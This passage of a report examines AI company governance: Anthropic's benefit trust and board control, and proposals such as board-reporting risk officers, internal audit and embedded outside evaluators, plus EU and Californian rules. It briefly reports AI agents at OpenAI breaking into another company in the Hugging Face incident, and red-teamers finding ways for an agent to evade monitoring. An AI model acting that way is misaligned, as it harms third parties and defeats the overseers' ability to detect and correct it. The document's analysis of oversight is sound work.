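According to the prospectus, Class T stock has no vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. The trustees cannot themselves reject a budget, a contract or a new model. They have to rely on the directors they elect. Some accounts make the trust seem more powerful than it is. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article published days before the prospectus, describes a trust that can block important company decisions.

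Those directors can block many decisions if they act together. Under Delaware law, the board has to approve a merger or a charter change before shareholders vote on it. Four directors could stop either at the board, and the founders could stop either in the shareholder vote. A sale of Anthropic would therefore normally need both groups' support.

Under the charter in force before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This gave the trustees time to act through their directors, but it did not give them a veto.

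### How others can limit the trust

The prospectus describes Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from several Nasdaq rules on independence. *KSL* attributes this status to the trust's power over the board. Anthropic uses the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, which hears in advance whom the trustees want to appoint. The trust exists to keep the company's leaders in check, but it has made it possible for one of them to sit on this committee.

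The committee can also refer some of the trust's choices to a staff vote, and one of the trust's four board seats requires an additional approval. Guo and Masulis's findings on independent nominating committees do not apply exactly, because the trust elects most of Anthropic's board without the committee's permission. But they give a reason to care about who decides when to call a staff vote.

The trustees, the board and investors originally shared the power to change the trust. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most amendments. In case they refused, it included "failsafe" provisions that let a sufficiently large majority of shareholders change the trust without their consent. The required majority grew as the trust gained power.

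The charter contained no such provision. It allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent, so loops concluded that the failsafe had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

Since the listing, the founders and employees matter more than investors. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. Both accounts can be right, because founders and employees are separate parties. But their interests often coincide, since both work for the company and many employees own its shares.

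The prospectus also provides for the founders' departure. Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, with only one up for election each year. If the trust's share were also gone, investors would need two annual elections to replace a majority of seven directors. The directors would still have to follow the rules on public benefit.

### Replacing a director over a release

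Suppose Anthropic wants to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The founders and the three directors they can elect support the release. One of the trust's directors also supports it, two oppose it, and the fourth seat is empty. The trustees decide to replace the director who favours the release.

| What the trustees have done | For release | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 4 | 2 | Release |
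| Removed the director | 3 | 2 | Release |
| Elected an opponent of the release in that director's place | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| Also filled the empty seat with an opponent | 3 | 4 | No release |

The founders' 50.1 percent cannot keep the director on the board, because the trust elects and removes its directors in a separate vote. But replacing one director would not stop the release. The board would tie, and the chief executive would break the tie if the rule from the old charter still applied. If all seven seats had been full, with three of the trust's directors opposed, one replacement would have been enough, so an empty seat can mean the trustees lose the decision.

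The trustees could face obstacles before reaching the last row. If the director held the seat that requires an additional approval, they could not choose a successor alone. If the nominating committee could refer the new appointment to the staff, Anthropic's employees might decide it. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Sam Altman in 2023, partly because the dispute threatened the value of their shares. Anthropic's staff also own shares, but many joined because they were worried about AI, and some might know about the danger first-hand. A staff vote could help the trustees if the safety team publicly agreed with them.

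The trustees might also act too slowly to stop a release. They have other jobs, and finding two suitable directors could take weeks, while a company can release a model in a day. They would also have to know about the disagreement. The law professor Kevin Frazier, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly leaves the decision on releasing a dangerous model to the board, so management might release it without a board vote. OpenAI's safety committee can order a delay without replacing anyone, so it is better suited to an urgent dispute over one model.

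The trustees' power may be more effective as a threat than when it is used. A director who knows the trust can remove him has a reason to ask for its view before voting, and if he changes his mind, nobody outside the company will know why. There is no public record of the trustees removing a director, which could mean that the threat works or that they have never seriously disagreed with the board.

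Even if the trustees won, the board would still need people to carry out its decision and money to pay for it. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, mostly on computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. Zinner notes that several of its suppliers own shares and have contractual rights over when it can draw on financing, but he found no sign that any had used those rights to apply pressure. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale, more than that year's bill, so it could afford a delay of a few months. Long delays would be harder, because the commitments depend on continued growth.

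### Is the trust too weak or too strong?

The designers' argument is mainly about directors' incentives. Anthropic expected directors who answered partly to the trustees to take more care over rare decisions with very large consequences, such as whether to test a model thoroughly before a rival released its own. It did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. The company called the trust an experiment and declined to recommend it to others. Berger and Simmerman are not neutral judges of the design, because their law firm, Wilson Sonsini, also advised Anthropic on its listing, but they have explained its logic more fully than anyone else.

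Critics have complained most about secrecy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the trust had its majority, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026. That year's events partly answer the criticism, because the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board and kept it through the largest change in the company's ownership. The rest remains unanswered because the trustees have not publicly opposed the founders on anything important.

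Frazier raises a different problem, calling the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders took part in choosing the first trustees, and trustees who pick their own successors may choose people like themselves. A trustee who upset the others could also lose the position within a year. This arrangement protects trustees from shareholders and management, but no outsider can easily replace them if they do the job badly.

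Jesse Fried makes the opposite objection to "mission guardians", that they can do too much harm. Fortune (2026) quotes him on Ben & Jerry's, which had an independent board that its owner, Unilever, could not easily remove. A dispute over sales in Israeli-occupied territory led to boycotts in 2021 and prompted seven American states to sell almost $1 billion of Unilever investments. Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months, though a fall that long can have many causes.

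Letting founders and employees overrule the trust partly answers Fried's worry, but it also weakens the trust in the case that worries the other critics, when founders and employees want to release something dangerous. It is hard to design a trust whose trustees can be overruled when they are wrong but not when they are right, because nobody knows at the time which is the case.

The trustees' duties are also hard to enforce because success is hard to measure. Experts interviewed in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought the company had wide leeway to decide whether it was benefiting society. A 10% fall in profits is easy to see, but if the company raises the risk of a catastrophe by 10%, the trustees may not know, and reasonable people could dispute the estimate for years.

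### Companies that foundations own

The closest established model is common in Denmark, where foundations control several of the largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about three-quarters of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but owns less than a third of the shares. The Carlsberg Foundation has similar control of the brewer Carlsberg. Both foundations use their income to support scientific research, among other causes.

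*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen, Børsting and colleagues, 2018) compares Danish companies owned by foundations with other Danish companies. The foundations rarely sold their stakes, and their companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. This supports Anthropic's hope that an unusual owner can protect a company from pressure for quick profits.

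The comparison does not show that foundation ownership caused these differences. Founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation when the company is already stable and profitable. Lower management turnover could reflect either patience or weak monitoring. Long survival also does not show that a company avoids harming the public. Carlsberg's foundation, for example, spends its dividends on science but does not try to reduce beer drinking.

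*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) compared foundations with one another and found that companies tended to do better when the foundation's managers were more separate from the company's, for instance because fewer people served on both boards. This is also a correlation, but it favours Anthropic's separate trustees over OpenAI's shared directors.

A foundation can use its power. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chairman and six other outside directors agreed to leave after failing to settle a dispute with the foundation over how much of the board to replace. The company had been losing ground in the market for weight-loss drugs. The foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, became chairman of the company the next month. He had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016, so he knew the business far better than most trustees could. But the dispute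 was about commercial performance, which the foundation and other shareholders both wanted to improve. Anthropic's trustees would face a harder test if they had to replace directors so that the company would make less money.

They would also have less money and voting power than a Danish foundation. A Danish foundation usually earns dividends that can pay for its own staff, and it can use its majority of votes on mergers and other shareholder decisions as well as to elect directors. The LTBT's share pays nothing, and Anthropic's founders hold the majority in the general vote. Danish foundations also answer to a public authority that can remove board members for serious misconduct. The LTBT has no equivalent supervisor, whereas two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's nonprofit.

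## Ways to give directors their own information and staff

Anthropic's trustees and OpenAI's safety committee oversee the companies part-time and depend heavily on them for information. Reformers have suggested reducing that dependence in several ways, such as paying a few directors to work much longer hours or putting outside researchers in the company's offices. To check management, directors need information, enough independence to use it, and the power to act on it. Most of the proposals would give directors information, on the assumption that they already have the independence and power.

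### Directors with time, analysts and shares

In *Board 3.0*, Gilson and Gordon (2019) proposed a successor to Eisenberg's monitoring board, whose directors they call "thinly informed, under-resourced, and boundedly motivated". They argue that companies have outgrown the monitoring board. Between 1976 and 2017, the revenue of the bank now called JPMorgan Chase rose from $1.8 billion to $99.6 billion, and its workforce grew from about 9,700 to about 252,500. Its board shrank over roughly the same period from 24 directors to about a dozen, because experts had come to believe that small boards monitor best. Adding directors would make the board unwieldy, and adding committees would leave each director knowing only part of the business.

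Their model is the private equity firm, which buys a whole company, puts its own people on the board and has analysts study the business for them. Debevoise's *European Funds Comment* (2019) explains that a listed company would keep its existing directors and add a few who serve on a strategy review committee. The new directors would have their own support staff and be paid based on the shares' long-term performance, according to the governance software company Diligent. In a later version, Gilson and Gordon (2020) suggested that private equity firms could also buy stakes in listed companies and help to change their boards.

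There is little evidence that this would work. In a McKinsey survey, *How public-company boards can thrive by adopting private equity practices*, 47 percent of boards at companies backed by private equity said they had a very high impact on value, compared with 11 percent at public companies. But these boards were rating themselves. A private equity firm also usually owns enough of the company to dismiss the chief executive, so its directors have power as well as information. A few well-briefed directors at a listed company would still need to persuade the rest of the board.

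Directors' shares are a bigger problem for an AI developer. A director with $5 million of stock would lose $500,000 if a safety delay cut the share price by 10 percent. Gilson and Gordon think the directors they propose would suit finance, where a company's failure can damage the whole economy. However, Minton and colleagues linked financial experts on American banks' boards to more risk before 2008. A larger stake and better analysts could strengthen that tendency.

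A developer could adopt the longer hours and the analysts without the shares. Three directors working half-time, about 1,000 hours a year each, would together work roughly three times as many hours as five directors working the usual 17 hours a month each. The half-time directors would need much higher pay, which could make them reluctant to upset whoever decides whether to reappoint them.

### Risk officers who report to the board

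A large company may already employ a chief risk officer who works full time on its dangers, so a cheaper reform is to have that officer report directly to the board. In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied 372 American banks. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly higher share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, and significantly higher return on equity, than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The usual measures of good governance, including board independence, mostly had either no significant link with performance or a negative one.

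Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the risk officer's standing more broadly, with an index for more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was an executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with banking experience.

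Banks that scored high in 2006 had fewer bad loans and better share returns in the crisis. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by a bank's average share return on the worst 5 percent of trading days, about twelve days a year. Tail risk matters more to the public than average profit does, because governments have to step in when banks suffer extreme losses.

A cautious bank may both respect its risk officer and lend carefully, in which case the officer's position did not cause the better results. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by following the same banks from 1995 to 2010, which controls for fixed differences between banks. It doesn't rule out the possibility that a new chief executive both promoted the risk officer and cut risky lending. Their index also measures the officer's status more than the reporting line, so it supports Aebi and colleagues'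 finding only indirectly.

Reporting directly to the board protects a risk officer only if the board also controls the officer's job. Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board the bank was growing too fast, and that James Crosby, the chief executive, had then dismissed him. HBOS denied that this was the reason, and a review by its auditor, KPMG, sided with the bank. Whoever was right, a risk officer whom the chief executive can dismiss has a reason to soften bad news. A board committee could avoid this by deciding the officer's appointment, pay and dismissal itself.

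The reform costs little money, but managers may be less open with a colleague who reports on them to the directors. It also gives the directors no new powers.

### An internal audit team

Many companies divide responsibility for risk into three "lines". In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that AI developers do the same. The first line would be the teams that build and release models, and the second would be the safety specialists who advise them and set limits. The third would be internal auditors, who would check whether the other two are doing what they should and report to the board instead of to management.

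Schuett argues that such a team could find weak safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks, and receive complaints from whistleblowers. He concedes it might not be enough but considers it an obvious first step because the methods already exist.

WorldCom's internal auditors showed why directors need their own source of information. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper's team found that the telephone company had recorded expenses improperly. Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, asked her to postpone the work. She went to the head of the board's audit committee, and the company disclosed the problem within weeks.

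A clean internal audit can reassure directors who ought to be worried. At Wells Fargo, internal auditors generally concluded that the bank's controls over improper sales were working, and they did not try to find out why so many employees were breaking the rules.

At an AI developer, auditors might be most useful for routine checks. Before the attack on Hugging Face, an auditor who didn't know how to build a model could have picked twenty of OpenAI's tests at random, asked for the monitoring records, and discovered that some tests were running unmonitored. Judging whether a monitor would recognise deception takes much rarer skills. Auditors also tend to follow an annual plan, so they could easily miss a problem that develops in a few weeks.

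Alphabet and Meta have internal auditors who report to the board's audit committee, as large listed companies generally do, but these auditors traditionally check finances and legal compliance. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) goes further by placing the company's rules for advanced models under independent internal audit and board oversight. There is no clear public sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has a team that audits model safety for its directors. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, which Not For Private Gain says is responsible for judging whether dangerous models have sufficient safeguards. In Schuett's scheme that is second-line work, and internal auditors would check how well the group does it.

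### Staff and lawyers for the safety committee

An internal audit team works for the company even if it reports to the directors. A committee could also have its own employees. The campaign Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose how much money, how many people and how much access to OpenAI's technology the safety committee gets, in specific numbers that outsiders can track from year to year. It also asks whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyers, and urges the nonprofit to appoint an independent chief executive with expertise in overseeing the company.

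In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already lets a listed company's audit committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers, and requires the company to pay for them. Independent lawyers matter to a safety committee because someone has to decide whether a disputed decision counts as "safety and security". If OpenAI's lawyers, who advise management, decide that, they in effect define the committee's powers.

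Ten analysts and lawyers at $1 million each would cost $10 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion over the year from March 2026, so even if it paid for them itself, they would take up about 1 percent of its budget. The larger drawback is that engineers would have to explain their work to a second set of people. Eisenberg's doubts about giving boards their own staff apply less here, because he was thinking of boards that would manage a whole company, and a safety committee has a much narrower job.

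Access to the company's systems may matter as much as the number of staff. OpenAI resumed the tests behind the Hugging Face attack ten days after its staff had linked them to suspicious activity, so a committee analyst who could read the incident log would have had time to alert the directors. The analyst might have missed the significance, as OpenAI's employees had in May, but would have had no stake in finishing the tests on time.

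OpenAI's safety committee can already halt a release, so better information would be more useful to it than to most boards. It would be less useful to Anthropic's trustees, who can only choose directors. Giving either group its own staff would not remove its members' conflicts of interest, such as D'Angelo's shares in one of OpenAI's chip suppliers.

### Outside assessors inside the company

Until recently, outside researchers mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, also points out that safety depends on the company's procedures as well as the model, and a tester who sees only the model cannot tell whether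 anyone is monitoring it.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access" and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. In October, Anthropic began giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The team has six people, and Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

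On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within the access agreed |
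| Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December, without pay |
| Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models | Training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers and will publish some findings |

Transluce has the most direct access to the directors. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will give the safety committee its complete findings and can take disputes over access or redactions directly to the committee. The public will see less, because OpenAI can ask for redactions and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The directors could therefore learn about a dangerous unreleased model that outsiders would not hear about, and they have the authority to respond.

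These terms are better than those for some earlier work. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. Under the Apollo terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo, for example, that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

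The access still falls well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. By December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had treated the assignment as "one part of one model's training" (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, EconoTimes, 2026).

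Even limited access can produce useful findings. In October, METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* described a three-week exercise in which two researchers found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, though the Hugging Face incident had given it a strong reason to do so anyway.

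Independence is harder to arrange. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, and the two organisations' employees are socially close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Hwang and Kim found that these kinds of ties matter on boards. But few people outside this circle could do the work, and METR has published findings that embarrassed the companies.

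Gyges is right that a bank supervisor has legal powers METR lacks, but those powers do not guarantee results. The Federal Reserve's supervisors saw Silicon Valley Bank's problems and acted too slowly. An assessor with no powers can still be useful if its findings reach someone who can stop a model, so the right to approach the safety committee may be the most valuable term in Transluce's agreement.

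In September, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. If developers choose and pay their own evaluators, the evaluators may have the same incentive to please their client that Andersen had as Enron's auditor. A levy on all developers, with an outside body choosing who evaluates whom, would weaken that incentive.

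### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has the most detailed rules on who should be responsible for AI risk. Companies can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter requires signatories to divide responsibility for the most serious risks among several levels of the company. A company can satisfy the requirement by:

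- giving oversight to a committee of the board or another suitable independent body
- making particular executives responsible for managing the risks
- having another executive, such as a chief risk officer, support and monitor that work, without also running research or product development
- putting someone in charge of checking the whole system, with the support of internal auditors or an equivalent

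This closely resembles Schuett's three lines with a board committee above them. The code also requires that the people with these responsibilities have suitable staff, money, information and computing power, which gives OpenAI's safety committee another argument for having its own analysts. But it does not specify how many analysts are enough, how independent the committee's members must be from the chief executive, or whether the committee must be able to stop a release.

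California's AI safety law, SB 53, is less specific about the board. Large developers must describe their "internal governance practices" in a published framework, but the law does not require a board committee, a risk officer or the directors' approval for a release. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, a small sum for companies of that size.

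One provision does get information to directors. It requires large developers to let employees who work on serious safety risks report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Boeing's engineers had no such channel before the 737 MAX crashes. But a quarter can be too long to wait. OpenAI's agents went from exchanging messages to breaking into another company in about two months.

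SB 53 also does not entitle Anthropic's trustees to these reports, because they are not directors. Zico Kolter is not a director of OpenAI Group either, but OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general gives him the same safety information its board gets. A developer could make up for this gap in the law by sending every report to whichever body is responsible for protecting its mission, and by sending urgent ones the same day.
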